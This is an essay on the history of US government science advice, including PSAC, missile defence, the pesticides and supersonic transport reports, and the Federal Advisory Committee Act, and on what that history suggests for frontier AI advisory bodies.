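# Lessons from US science advisory institutions for advising governments on frontier AI risk

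## What science advisers do for governments, and what frontier AI asks of them

Science advice is the expert knowledge government officials use to decide questions they cannot judge for themselves, such as whether a missile defence would work or which vaccines a child should receive. The United States gathers much of it through committees of outside experts. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a report for the US Congress's research service, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) counted 1,021 such federal committees in the 2023 financial year. The Trump administration has since closed many of them, and in 2026 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, put the number at more than 750.

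Officials sometimes ignore or misreport scientific advice, pick advisers who already agree with them, or close a body whose findings they dislike. All of this has happened to American advisory bodies since the 1950s. Governments are now building new bodies to advise on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The older cases are relevant because the design problem is largely the same. A government has to pay for and listen to people who may tell it that it is wrong.

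### Four forms of advice

In its training slides, the International Network for Government Science Advice (INGSA, 2023) sorts advisory structures by their distance from government, from academies and think tanks on the outside to in-house services and individual advisers on the inside, and treats them all as equally valid. That may be fair in general, but the structures differ a good deal in how well they suit any particular job.

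A personal adviser works full time for one decision-maker. President Eisenhower created the post of science adviser in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The adviser can answer a question the same afternoon, and can be blunter in private than most officials would be in writing. Much of the work is confidential advice that only the recipient may release. But one person cannot master every field, and the adviser has access only while the president is willing to listen.

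A part-time committee of outsiders covers more subjects. The best-known American example, the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC, 1957 to 1973), had eighteen scientists and engineers who met for two days a month. Members of such committees earn their living elsewhere, so losing the seat does them little harm. They also know things that officials do not. Hilary Babcock, who sat on a federal committee on hospital infections until the government ended it, told NPR that agency staff know the research literature well but do not work in hospitals, so they cannot easily tell which guidance a ward could follow (*Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say*, 2026).

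A committee that works two days a month cannot run experiments or sustain a long analysis. Committees also vary in quality. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences, a private body with a congressional charter to advise the government, had more than 6,000 scientists and engineers on nearly a thousand committees. According to that year's *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, these ranged from a thoughtful group on science and public policy to industry-dominated panels on textile dyeing and dog nutrition.

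A permanent analytic staff can spend a year on one question and still remember the answer five years later. Congress created such a staff by law in 1972, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which operated from late 1973 until 1995. But a permanent staff needs a permanent budget, which its critics can cut, and its specialists lose touch with current research unless the office keeps bringing in active researchers.

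Unlike those three forms, which mostly weigh evidence that other people have produced, a testing laboratory produces its own. For AI, this evidence typically comes from model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, before or after its release. The US Commerce Department runs a centre for this work. A laboratory can catch a developer's mistake that no committee would find by reading the developer's report. It cannot settle what a government should do about the result, and it needs access to the model, which requires either the developer's consent or a law that compels access.

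### Independence, technical credibility and influence

Independence is an advisory body's freedom to reach and state findings that its sponsor or the industry it studies dislikes. Technical credibility is informed outsiders' confidence that the body's findings are competent and honestly reported. Influence is the effect of its advice on decisions. Officials often request, praise or publish advice that changes nothing, so it is easy to mistake their attention for influence.

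Researchers on science and policy often use a related set of terms from Cash and colleagues. *From regional climate models to usable information* explains that, under this scheme, information has to be salient (relevant to the people deciding), credible, and legitimate (produced fairly, with regard for the interests at stake) all at once. Advice can have all three properties and still not influence decisions.

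A recent American case shows how a gain in influence can weaken the other two. In April 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, hand-picked five researchers who dispute the scientific consensus on climate change. Their task was to review the science behind the "endangerment finding", the 2009 determination by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Unlike most advisers, this Climate Working Group had a decision waiting for its work. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026), a statement by one of the groups that sued over the panel, quotes an email from a political appointee assuring the members that the EPA would wait for their work and include it in its rulemaking. The EPA's proposal to rescind the finding cited their report 22 times.

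The advisers were chosen for their known views and worked to the timetable of the decision they were meant to support, so they could show little independence. Their report then lost credibility. The Energy Department's own reviewers had called findings in it "misleading" and "factually incorrect", and 85 climate scientists wrote a rebuttal. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law in forming the panel.

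When the EPA rescinded the endangerment finding in February, it argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority over the matter, and it disclaimed any reliance on the report in a footnote. Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program thinks the agency probably saw the scientific argument as a legal liability. The agency told Inside Climate News, for *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, that it "did not engage at all" with the group, which the emails appear to contradict. The government got the policy it wanted without acknowledging any role for the report it had commissioned to support that policy.

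Advisers can also trade public credibility for access by keeping their advice confidential. In *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) examined American controversies including supersonic transport, missile defence, the insecticide DDT and nuclear reactor safety. In every case, they found, officials had ignored much of the most important technical advice or misrepresented it in public, and what scientists said openly influenced the outcome more than what they said in confidence. But they chose issues that had become national debates, which rarely happens when an official quietly follows confidential advice. Their cases therefore show that secrecy makes advice easy to ignore or misrepresent, but not how often confidential advice works.

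### Arguing for a policy or setting out the options

Advisers also have to decide what kind of help they are offering. The standard distinction comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke's book *The Honest Broker*. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single preferred policy, while an honest broker tries to widen or at least clarify it and leaves the decision to whoever has the authority to make it. Pielke also describes the pure scientist, who stays out of policy, and the science arbiter, who answers decision-makers' factual questions.

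In a talk reported by The Working Waterfront, Pielke explained the roles using the example of a visitor who asks locals where to eat. The pure scientist hands over the government's guide to a healthy diet. The arbiter names three or four waterfront places that serve lobster. The advocate sends the visitor to McDonald's, and the visitor may wonder whether the advocate owns shares in it. The honest broker gives the visitor a list of options.

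In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of the book, Pielke (2007) calls advocacy a noble role in a democracy but objects to "stealth advocacy", in which experts present a policy preference as though it followed from the science. In a later summary of the framework, Pielke adds that one person can hardly act as an honest broker on a heated subject, because nobody sees the whole range of options or is free of bias, so the role suits committees better than individuals.

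The obvious objection is that somebody has to draw up the list of options. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, raises this doubt in its title. An adviser who leaves out an option because it seems absurd, or who describes one option's costs in more detail than another's, has already steered the decision. I think most practitioners would accept that the distinction still holds as a matter of degree. It is still useful to ask an advisory body whether its report would be of any use to a minister with different values.

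### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress tried to address some of these concerns in 1972 with the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Two years earlier, a House committee had found that advisory committees had multiplied without any overall policy, and a Senate report warned that without public scrutiny they could exert influence "not in the public interest". The Act covers any group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, if at least one member is not a federal employee.

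A committee may not meet until its sponsor has filed a charter stating the committee's purpose, duties and expected cost, and the official it reports to. Committees expire after two years unless the president or agency renews them or Congress has set a different term (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Federal Advisory Committees*, 2023). Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and the sponsor must guard against undue influence by special interests or by whoever makes the appointments. Meetings are open to the public, with advance notice and detailed minutes. An agency head may close part of a meeting on specified grounds, including classified matters and trade secrets, but must give the reasons in writing.

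A less familiar clause requires the president or a delegate to tell Congress, within a year of a presidential committee's public report, what action will follow or why none will. This requirement doesn't apply if the president keeps the advice confidential.

The Act has wide exemptions. It does not cover committees of the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve, committees made up wholly of federal employees, or committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates. The Director of National Intelligence can exempt others on security grounds. The government's implementing rule also exempts subcommittees that report to a parent committee, and groups that an agency assembles only to exchange facts. The Energy Department claimed the last of these exemptions for its climate panel, but Judge William Young rejected the claim and ruled that the panel "was a Federal Advisory Committee",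 according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026).

Courts enforced the balance rule in 2026 as well. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had dismissed all 17 members of the government's main vaccine committee and appointed replacements. Medical organisations accused several of the replacements of promoting vaccine scepticism. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the new appointments, ruling that they probably breached the Act. The charge against Kennedy was politicisation, which means choosing advisers, or altering, withholding or misreporting their findings, to suit a political aim.

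The Act does much less to protect a committee that its sponsor wants to end. A *Nature* analysis, reprinted in *Scientific American* as *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, found that the health department ended 77 advisory committees in 2025, compared with two in the 2024 financial year, and that its open committee meetings fell to 91 from a ten-year average of 255. The White House called the committees it had dissolved "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", and some probably were. Carrie Wolinetz, who used to run several such panels at the National Institutes of Health, agrees that a few become obsolete. Earlier presidents also made cuts; a 1993 order told agencies to end a third of the committees they had created at their own discretion.

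An executive order cannot abolish a statutory body, meaning one created by legislation, but a president or agency can stop it from working. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that a statutory committee without a current charter cannot conduct business, and under the Act no committee can meet without a federal official's approval. In 2025, the leaders of the National Institutes of Health did not convene a review board that Congress had mandated while they cut thousands of research projects, even though the board still existed.

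### What is different about frontier AI

Companies hold most of the evidence about frontier AI. They have the models, including unreleased ones, the training records, their own test results and the logs of what customers do. Outsiders see only the public product and what the company chooses to publish. In climate science, Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist whose work the climate panel cited, could point out in public that the panel's report used her finding that some crops grow faster in air rich in carbon dioxide but ignored her finding that wheat and rice lose about a tenth of their protein, because the research was open. Nobody outside an AI company can check a safety claim that way if it rests on unpublished tests. The 1972 Act gives a committee no power to demand a firm's records, and a firm that volunteers them will usually want the meeting closed.

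Many of the people best able to interpret that evidence work for the companies or own their shares. Conflict of interest is already the standard charge against advisers of every persuasion. Kennedy justified dismissing the vaccine committee by calling it a "rubber stamp" for the pharmaceutical industry, and the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the EPA's science board, which the agency refilled in April 2026, includes several people from the chemical industry. On an AI panel, the charge would often be true of the most knowledgeable members. Excluding them would protect the panel's independence but reduce its technical credibility somewhat, because fewer members would have built or tested a frontier model.

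The capabilities of these models change within months, faster than American committees work. The EPA announced new members for its clean-air committee in March 2026, nearly a year after it had asked for nominations. A developer can replace its leading model faster than that, so a committee may report on systems that few people still use. Some advisory bodies also have less specialist knowledge than before. The Energy Department closed six expert panels in August 2025, including one on scientific computing, and merged their work into a single committee. That committee first met in March 2026, and the department asked it to study priorities for AI and quantum science. Juan Meza, a mathematician who served on the computing panel, doubts that members with only passing knowledge of some of these fields can give good advice on them.

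Finally, experts disagree about the largest risks: whether AI systems could escape human control, how much they would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and how soon either might happen. This disagreement makes the requirement of balance hard to meet. Critics could readily see that a panel of five climate dissenters was unbalanced, because they could compare its views with the field's settled position. Experts have no settled position on the gravest AI risks, so choosing a panel's members comes close to choosing its conclusion. A divided panel has trouble acting as an arbiter, since the facts it would need are in dispute. It can still act as an honest broker by setting out the consequences of each policy if the members who favour it are wrong, and which test results would change their minds.

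## How the President's Science Advisory Committee won influence, 1957–1967

PSAC grew out of the Science Advisory Committee that Harry Truman set up in the Office of Defense Mobilization in 1951, during the Korean War. Truman never asked the committee for advice, and its members nearly resigned together, according to Rigden (2007), in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*. They decided instead to wait and see whether the next president would make better use of them.

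Eisenhower's meeting with the committee in March 1954 led to a 42-man study of surprise attack under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The physicist Richard Garwin, who later served two terms on PSAC, credits that study with originating the U-2 spy plane and the first photographic reconnaissance satellites (Garwin (2012), in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee*). So the scientists had already been useful to Eisenhower when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957.

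Eleven days after the launch, the committee met the president again. Its chairman, the Columbia physicist I. I. Rabi, had been friends with Eisenhower since Eisenhower was president of the university. Rabi argued that Eisenhower needed a science adviser because many of the questions reaching him had a strong scientific component. Killian added that the adviser would need the support of a committee. Eisenhower agreed to both, and Killian took the job in November. Only a few weeks before the appointment, according to Time's *Turnabout*, Eisenhower had answered a reporter's question about such a post with "I hadn't thought of that". Later in November, he moved the committee into the White House and enlarged it.

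No statute established PSAC. The president appointed its members, and the members nominated their chairman, who in practice was always the science adviser. Congress had no say in either choice.

### Why the members carried weight

In November 1957 the Army proposed to turn its anti-aircraft missile into a defence against ballistic missiles within three years, for $6.7 billion. The Air Force sent the Joint Chiefs of Staff a paper doubting the Army's system, and a few days later announced that it was developing its own. Eisenhower had almost nobody in the White House who could judge between the two systems.

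Many of the committee's scientists had led the wartime work on radar and the atomic bomb and had advised the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission ever since, so generals could not easily dismiss them as amateurs. They also knew one another well from the wartime laboratories. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist who succeeded Killian as science adviser in 1959, recalled that scientists "seemed less tainted by particular interests and constituencies" than the president's other advisers.

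The committee's members did have interests, though. James Fisk served on it while he was a senior executive of Bell Telephone Laboratories, which was designing the Army's missile defence. Presidents also tended to pick scientists whose politics they shared, as Primack and von Hippel describe in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*. They cite a 1971 study of missile defence by Anne Cahn, who found that, with very few exceptions, presidential science advisers favoured deployment only if they also advised the Defense Department, and Pentagon advisers opposed it only if they also advised the president. Each side may have chosen advisers who already agreed with it, or the advisers may have adopted the views of the people they worked with. Either way, PSAC was more independent of the armed services than of the president.

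### How the committee worked

PSAC's part-time members served staggered four-year terms. For most subjects they set up a panel of ten to fifteen specialists, typically including one or two PSAC members. About a dozen panels worked at any time, and they involved several hundred scientists altogether. PSAC and the science adviser shared a full-time staff of about a dozen scientists. The staff provided a secretary for each panel and kept its work moving between meetings.

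A panel first called in and questioned the agencies and contractors responsible for a programme. It then drafted a report, which the full committee reviewed before it went to the president or the agency concerned. *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee* (1975), the Eisenhower Library's guide to the committee's papers, lists only one meeting a year between Eisenhower and the full committee. Day to day, the committee reached the president through the science adviser, whose office was responsible for keeping the president informed about the agencies' technical programmes.

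All PSAC members held high-level security clearances, and panelists working on space and intelligence held special ones. They could therefore examine the same tests and cost studies as the officials they were checking. In return, they had to keep their advice confidential, and the president decided what to publish. The White House released some reports, including one on space in March 1958 and two on research and education over the following fourteen months (National Science Foundation, 1959). But most PSAC reports dealt with military matters and were still secret in 1974.

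The committee ran no programmes, so it had none to defend. Its main job was to check, for the president and the Budget Bureau, what the agencies told them, since an agency proposing a weapon usually wanted to build it. Garwin recalls that PSAC also did little lobbying for research money, because members saw that as a conflict of interest. His memory may be slightly generous, since panels under Eisenhower did study the funding of basic research and of particle accelerators, fields in which some members worked.

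### Missile defence under Eisenhower and Kennedy

The Army's Nike-Zeus system was meant to use nuclear-armed interceptors to destroy Soviet missiles in the last part of their flight. PSAC's scientists did not oppose the idea at first. In late October 1957, Rabi, speaking for the old committee, urged Eisenhower to begin work on an anti-missile system at once. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records the reasoning that a nuclear explosion near an early Soviet warhead would probably set it off prematurely, with only a small blast.

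The scientists grew more doubtful as they studied decoys. A panel under Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer, heard from the Army, Bell Laboratories and the people designing decoys for American missiles. In the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the AICBM Panel* (May 1959), the panel called Nike-Zeus "appallingly complex" but respected its engineers and wanted development to continue. (AICBM stood for anti-intercontinental ballistic missile.) To protect American bombers and missiles, the panel preferred to disperse them, shelter them, keep them moving or launch them quickly on warning. Killian and Wiesner took these conclusions to Eisenhower in person on 3 June, along with Wiesner's paper *Warning and Defense in the Missile Age* (1959).

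By November the panel had cost studies from Bell Laboratories, the Army and the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group. Its second *Report of the AICBM Panel* explained that a decoy weighing 2 to 4 per cent as much as a real nose cone could look identical on radar down to an altitude of about 170,000 feet. Each Soviet missile might therefore present 5 to 30 objects, and the defence would have to shoot at all of them.

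The panel then compared what the defender would spend to destroy one missile with what the attacker would spend to send it. With no decoys and missiles arriving one at a time, the Pentagon group put the ratio at about 2 to 1 against the defender. If the missiles arrived within a minute or so of each other, the ratio rose to 4 to 1. Adding two decoys per missile raised it to 15 to 1, at which point the Soviet Union could afford to outbuild any defence. An attacker could also explode weapons upwind, beyond the interceptors' range, and kill people in the defended cities with fallout, unless the country had built shelters.

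A majority of the panel now opposed spending $137 million to prepare for production, and the panel noted in its report that some members disagreed. The panel thought Nike-Zeus could probably stop an accidental launch or a small attack, but it left the president to decide whether that was worth $2 billion to $3 billion, calling this "a matter of national policy that transcends technical and military considerations". Eisenhower barred production but kept the research going, according to Time's *The ABM*.

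John Kennedy attacked that decision in the 1960 campaign. Once in office, he heard the same technical case from his own science advisers and declined to deploy. In *Advising or Legitimizing*, Primack and von Hippel credit the advisers with changing his mind.

The most detailed example of their advice is *Limited Deployment, NIKE-ZEUS* (1961), a memorandum to Wiesner, by then Kennedy's science adviser, on a Pentagon plan to defend six cities. In it, the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky set out the missile defence panel's view. The panel considered a city with 24 interceptors, each 80 per cent reliable, facing 12 missiles that arrived together without decoys. It put the chance that at least one missile got through at 40 per cent. If two interceptors go after each missile, both fail 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the defence stops all twelve with a probability of 0.96 to the twelfth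 power, or about 61 per cent.

Panofsky's memorandum also addressed each of the Pentagon's reasons for its plan to protect six cities in six years. A small power trying to blackmail the United States could simply threaten a seventh city. Fear of an accidental launch was a reason to protect Washington quickly instead. The panel suspected that the plan's size reflected only a sum of money that somebody thought reasonable. It rejected this deployment on these grounds but did not rule out every limited deployment.

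Kennedy also heard from General Maxwell Taylor, whose *Memorandum From the President's Military Representative (Taylor) to President Kennedy* (1961) urged him to begin production "with enthusiasm and confidence". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, forwarded it with a note that most of the president's other aides disagreed. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* records the outcome. The Army had asked for full development and the defence of 27 cities, but it got only the development.

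It is hard to say how much of this was PSAC's doing. McNamara also opposed deployment, and the $20 billion cost seems to have been a major reason Lyndon Johnson turned down another proposal in late 1965. Kennedy's reversal of his campaign position is better evidence of influence, since he had a political reason to keep it. It probably also helped that the panel could repeat its advice each year, unlike a committee that disbands after one report. Garwin, who served on the panel throughout PSAC's life, recalls that every year the Army had a system ready to deploy and the panel sent the president a Top Secret memorandum explaining how an enemy could defeat it.

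### The pesticides report of 1963

PSAC's best-known public success was on pesticides rather than weapons. In June 1962 *The New Yorker* published the articles by the biologist Rachel Carson that became *Silent Spring*. They described how DDT and similar pesticides persisted in the environment and built up in animals and people. Garwin handed out copies at a PSAC meeting and pressed for an independent study. A panel of federal officials had already begun an inquiry, but the job passed to PSAC, apparently because Kennedy was concerned.

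The National Academy of Sciences already had two committees on pesticides. Their chairmen both reviewed *Silent Spring* unfavourably, one under the headline "Silence, Miss Carson". Several members of the wildlife committee had close ties to the Agriculture Department and pesticide makers, and every statement in its reports needed the unanimous approval of the subcommittee responsible. The committee gave two pages to the wildlife that farm spraying killed, when American farmers were using an estimated three billion pounds of pesticide preparations a year. Primack and von Hippel think the unanimity rule and the members' ties explain much of this evasiveness, and I see no better explanation.

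Wiesner chose a different mix for the PSAC panel: three PSAC members, four university scientists, the director of Connecticut's agricultural research station and a conservationist from the Audubon Society. They met several times over eight months. Carson spent most of a day with them, and they found her more moderate than her book's dramatic passages had led them to expect.

The Agriculture Department, which by law both promoted farming and regulated pesticides, resisted the panel. Its officials treated pesticide use as all or nothing and refused to discuss the merits of particular chemicals. Company scientists stressed that their products were safe and expensive to develop. In what one panel member called a "long hot session", the department described its plan to wipe out a beetle in Norfolk, Virginia, by spraying the city with a persistent chemical considerably more toxic than DDT. The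 panel objected strongly, but the spraying went ahead on schedule.

The panel concluded that small doses of persistent pesticides could harm wildlife, and perhaps people, over long periods. It called for animal tests for cancer, genetic damage and birth defects, and criticised the government's campaigns to eradicate whole insect species. It wrote that "elimination of the use of persistent toxic pesticides should be the goal" and credited Carson with alerting the public. Kennedy released the report on 15 May 1963 and said he had already asked the agencies to carry out its recommendations.

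The press treated the report as a vindication of Carson, and scientific debate about pesticides became less personal. The report and a broader PSAC report on pollution two years later helped turn federal policy away from mass spraying. Laboratory tests that followed the first report's recommendations later showed that the herbicide 2,4,5-T could cause birth defects. Private use changed more slowly, and groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund needed about another decade to curb the commercial misuse of persistent pesticides.

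This case was also unusually favourable. Primack and von Hippel chose it to show the system at its best, the president wanted the report, and the issue reached PSAC only because a writer had made it famous. They note that official advisers rarely raise new problems themselves.

### Losing position in the White House

Guyford Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation and became science adviser in 1973, thought PSAC's standing had been declining for years before the open quarrels of the Nixon presidency. In *Tumult* (2002), a memoir chapter, he traces the decline to changes in the White House that began under Kennedy.

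Under Eisenhower, the science adviser and PSAC had been almost the only people in the White House working on national security. Bundy then greatly enlarged the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. This gave the science adviser and PSAC a larger rival with the same access. According to Garwin, Chester Cooper, who worked on Vietnam for Bundy in the same building where PSAC met, did not know the committee existed, even though three of its panels were deeply involved in the war.

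PSAC's agenda meanwhile spread to the environment, food and eventually energy. A panel could give Eisenhower a fairly definite answer on whether missiles should use solid fuel. Questions such as car emission standards involved wider economic and political choices, and Stever found that the advice on them came with more "on the other hand". The pesticides report doesn't fit this argument well, since it gave quite definite advice on one of the softer subjects. Stever also blames competing White House offices, but of the three he lists, only the National Aeronautics and Space Council existed in the 1960s.

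Wiesner needed more staff, and in 1962 the adviser's staff became the Office of Science and Technology, through which PSAC also received its funds. Congress funded the office and could question its head about the office, but not about private advice to the president. Stever says this arrangement caused confusion but worked.

The Vietnam War did more damage. As it dragged on, Johnson and the political staff began to lose confidence in the White House scientists, even though PSAC panels were trying to help the military fight it, for instance with sensors and more accurate bombing. Primack and von Hippel add a simpler explanation, that Sputnik had made presidents need scientists and the need faded once the United States was clearly ahead in missiles and space. Rigden dates the peak of scientists' influence earlier, to the end of Eisenhower's term in January 1961.

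By 1967, access to the president no longer guaranteed influence. On 4 January, Johnson heard the Joint Chiefs argue for defending 25 cities, then heard from his science adviser, Donald Hornig, and Hornig's three predecessors. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) records Johnson's summary, "the Chiefs wish to go all the way; the scientists say No". The scientists were less united on a smaller "thin" system. Primack and von Hippel write that they all opposed one, but according to the White House notes, Hornig leaned towards supporting it if it would help negotiations with the Soviet Union, and Killian called it the most sensible first step if politics required one. In September, under pressure from the Joint Chiefs, Congress and Richard Nixon, McNamara announced a thin system. Several of the scientists who had lost the argument in private then took it to Congress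 and the public.

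## Supersonic transport, missile defence and the end of the committee, 1967–1973

As missile defence became a public issue, a dispute also grew over a supersonic airliner that the government had been paying to develop since 1963. PSAC's scientists advised on both projects, mostly against them, and several eventually gave their views to Congress.

### An airliner that outgrew its limits

*The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent*, recounts how President Kennedy committed the government in June 1963 to a faster American rival to Concorde, which Britain and France were already developing. Pan American World Airways had just taken options on six Concordes. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates in Kennedy's proposal, had found "no economic justification" for the programme. Officials went ahead because they feared that foreign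 aircraft would damage American prestige, the balance of payments and the aircraft industry.

Kennedy's proposal called for an aircraft that would weigh 350,000 pounds, fly 4,000 miles at more than 2.2 times the speed of sound, cost about as much to operate as an ordinary jet and make no more engine noise than one. The proposal also limited the sonic boom, the shock wave that an aircraft trails while flying faster than sound. The boom sounds like an explosion to people on the ground in a strip tens of miles wide under the whole supersonic part of the flight.

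Engineers measure a sonic boom by the sudden rise in air pressure it causes, in pounds per square foot. Kennedy's limits were 1.5 in cruise and 2 during acceleration. The proposal predicted scattered public reaction at 1.5 and likened a boom of 2.5 to "close range thunder or explosion". Kennedy also told Congress that the government might redirect or stop the project if the technical problems proved too hard, the economics were poor or the booms disturbed the public too much.

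In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the project, tested public tolerance by exposing the 300,000 people of Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot. By the end, more than 15,000 people had complained, and almost 5,000 had claimed for broken glass and plaster, which cost the government $218,000. In the final poll, 73 per cent of residents thought they could learn to live with booms of that strength. Even these booms were weaker than the cruise limit in Kennedy's proposal.

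Boeing had won the contract with a wing that changed its angle in flight, but after another year of work it admitted that the machinery for moving the wing was too heavy. The FAA chose to build a larger and louder aircraft rather than accept a less economical one of the original size or cancel the project. An unnamed official had already told the *New York Times* in 1966, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The new design weighed 750,000 pounds, as much as a Boeing 747, and its expected boom was 2 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration. The FAA had also picked General Electric's engine over a quieter one from Pratt and Whitney.

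Government science advisers increasingly doubted that the public would accept supersonic flights over populated areas, but they said so mostly in reports to officials. William Shurcliff, who helped administer a particle accelerator run by Harvard and MIT, took the issue to the public. In March 1967 he co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which he ran from home in the evenings and at weekends. He sent some 200 newspapers press releases and maps of the "bang zones" under likely flight paths. He had only public information to work from.

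### The Garwin report

Richard Nixon ordered two reviews of the project soon after he took office in January 1969. An interdepartmental committee divided the subject among several panels. One found that the foreign competition which had prompted the project was not materialising, and another seriously doubted that the aircraft could compete with subsonic jets. A third concluded that "a very high percentage of people affected" would find the sonic booms intolerable.

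The other review came from outside government. Nixon had asked his science adviser, the physicist Lee DuBridge, for an "independent assessment", according to *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr.* (Bazelon, 1971), the ruling in a later lawsuit over the resulting report. DuBridge convened a panel of experts under Richard Garwin, then a PSAC member. After about a month's work, the panel recommended that the government end the development contracts and stop supporting the prototype. DuBridge privately agreed, and wrote in March 1969 that the government should not subsidise "a device which has neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance".

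On 23 September Nixon announced that the project would continue, so that the United States would keep leading the world in air transport. His only concession was a promise, through the transportation secretary, that the aircraft would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States. The White House tried to keep both reviews secret. Henry Reuss, a congressman from Wisconsin, got the interdepartmental papers released that autumn, but Congress still approved the money by its usual wide margins. The project's main supporters in the Senate came from Washington State, Boeing's home, and chaired committees that could help or hurt other senators' projects, an advantage that disclosing the technical case did not overcome.

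The Garwin report stayed secret. In April 1970 DuBridge wrote to Reuss that it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that the report was highly critical of the project. This was at best misleading, because the report recommended ending the project. The same month, Senator William Proxmire asked the members of the interdepartmental committee whether they had changed their minds, and only DuBridge had. He told another congressman, "I am a soldier", and said he would support the president's decision. His successor, Edward David of Bell Telephone Laboratories, also withheld the report, and in December 1970 issued a statement with 34 scientists and engineers criticising the Senate for voting against the aircraft.

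The science adviser also chaired PSAC, so the committee depended on one person to present its findings to the president and, if the president rejected them, to defend that decision in public.

### How the project lost in Congress

Several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify after DuBridge mentioned Garwin's report in public. Garwin discussed the aircraft but not the report or his advice. He explained that each time Boeing failed to meet the specifications, the FAA issued easier ones that described a worse aircraft.

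Garwin's most widely quoted point was that one supersonic transport would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The design produced 125 perceived-noise decibels, while the limit for new subsonic jets was 108. Every 10 decibels represents a tenfold increase in sound energy, so a gap of 17 decibels is a factor of 10^1.7, or about 50. The Transportation Department disputed the comparison, but the technical witnesses agreed with him.

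Russell Train, who chaired the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, broke with the administration while still in office. In May 1970 he warned that exhaust from 500 supersonic aircraft could raise the amount of water in the part of the stratosphere where they flew by 50 to 100 per cent and destroy some of its ozone. Later work suggested that water vapour mattered less than Train feared and nitrogen oxides more. A Proxmire aide credited Train with putting a "stamp of seriousness" on worries previously dismissed as scare stories. George Eads, a young Princeton economist, produced a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes for the project than they would get back in subcontracts.

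The House approved funding for the aircraft by only 176 votes to 172 in May 1970. The Senate rejected it by 52 to 41 in December, and in March 1971 both houses voted to end the project, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion on it. An aide to one of the Washington senators said that vote trading works only while an issue is too small to attract national attention. Primack and von Hippel think that environmental fears made the aircraft a national issue, but that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had more urgent uses for the money. The Garwin report can have had little effect on the result, because it was still secret when Congress voted. Garwin, who chaired the panel, influenced Congress with arguments he was free to make in public.

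### *Soucie v. David*

Friends of the Earth's executive director, Gary Soucie, and a Sierra Club representative sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, which gives the public access to federal agencies' records. The trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that the Office of Science and Technology, which DuBridge and then David headed, was part of the president's staff and not an agency.

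An appeals court reversed him on 13 April 1971, a few weeks after the project had died. Chief Judge Bazelon accepted that an office which only advised the president might count as staff. But this office had also taken over a duty to evaluate federal research programmes. When Congress let the president create it in 1962, members had expected the office to give them information. It was therefore an agency, and the Garwin report was one of its records, even though the president had asked for the study.

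The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether any of the Act's exemptions applied, without ordering the government to hand over the report. It advised that the exemption for internal memoranda generally protects advice and deliberation but not facts. The government then released the report by August (ELR, *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David*, 1971), so no court decided how much of it a president could have kept secret.

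Judge Malcolm Wilkey agreed with the result but defended confidential advice. He argued that officials need frank opinions and will hear fewer of them if their advisers fear disclosure. He also thought the lawsuit unnecessary, because Congress could call any member of the panel and ask about the aircraft, as long as it did not ask what that person had told the president. Garwin had already testified on those terms before three committees.

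### Advisers cited for decisions they opposed

In the missile defence dispute, officials went further than withholding advice and used advisers' names to support decisions that many of them opposed. Robert McNamara did this in September 1967, in the speech announcing a limited defence, later called Sentinel, against a future Chinese missile force. He spent much of the speech arguing against a larger system aimed at Soviet missiles, and named four presidential science advisers and three Pentagon research directors who had "unanimously recommended against" it.

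This was true, but McNamara did not mention what the seven thought of the system he was announcing. Primack and von Hippel say all of them except John Foster, then the Pentagon's research director, opposed it too. They probably overstate the opposition, since White House notes from January 1967 show that two of the science advisers were willing to consider a thin system. Even so, a listener could easily have concluded that seven eminent scientists supported the whole policy.

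Garwin and the physicist Hans Bethe, both long-standing members of PSAC's missile panel, responded in March 1968 with an article in *Scientific American* on how an attacker could defeat such a defence. In *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”* (2022), Garwin calls the article a public summary of the panel's work. The article grew out of a talk they had given in December 1967. Bethe said he had spent the ten days before the talk on the telephone, urging defence officials to clear it.

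Local residents soon opposed Sentinel, because ten of its fifteen sites were in major urban areas and they did not want nuclear warheads nearby. The new Nixon administration suspended it in February 1969 and on 14 March replaced it with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment but would first protect American missile silos in Montana and North Dakota.

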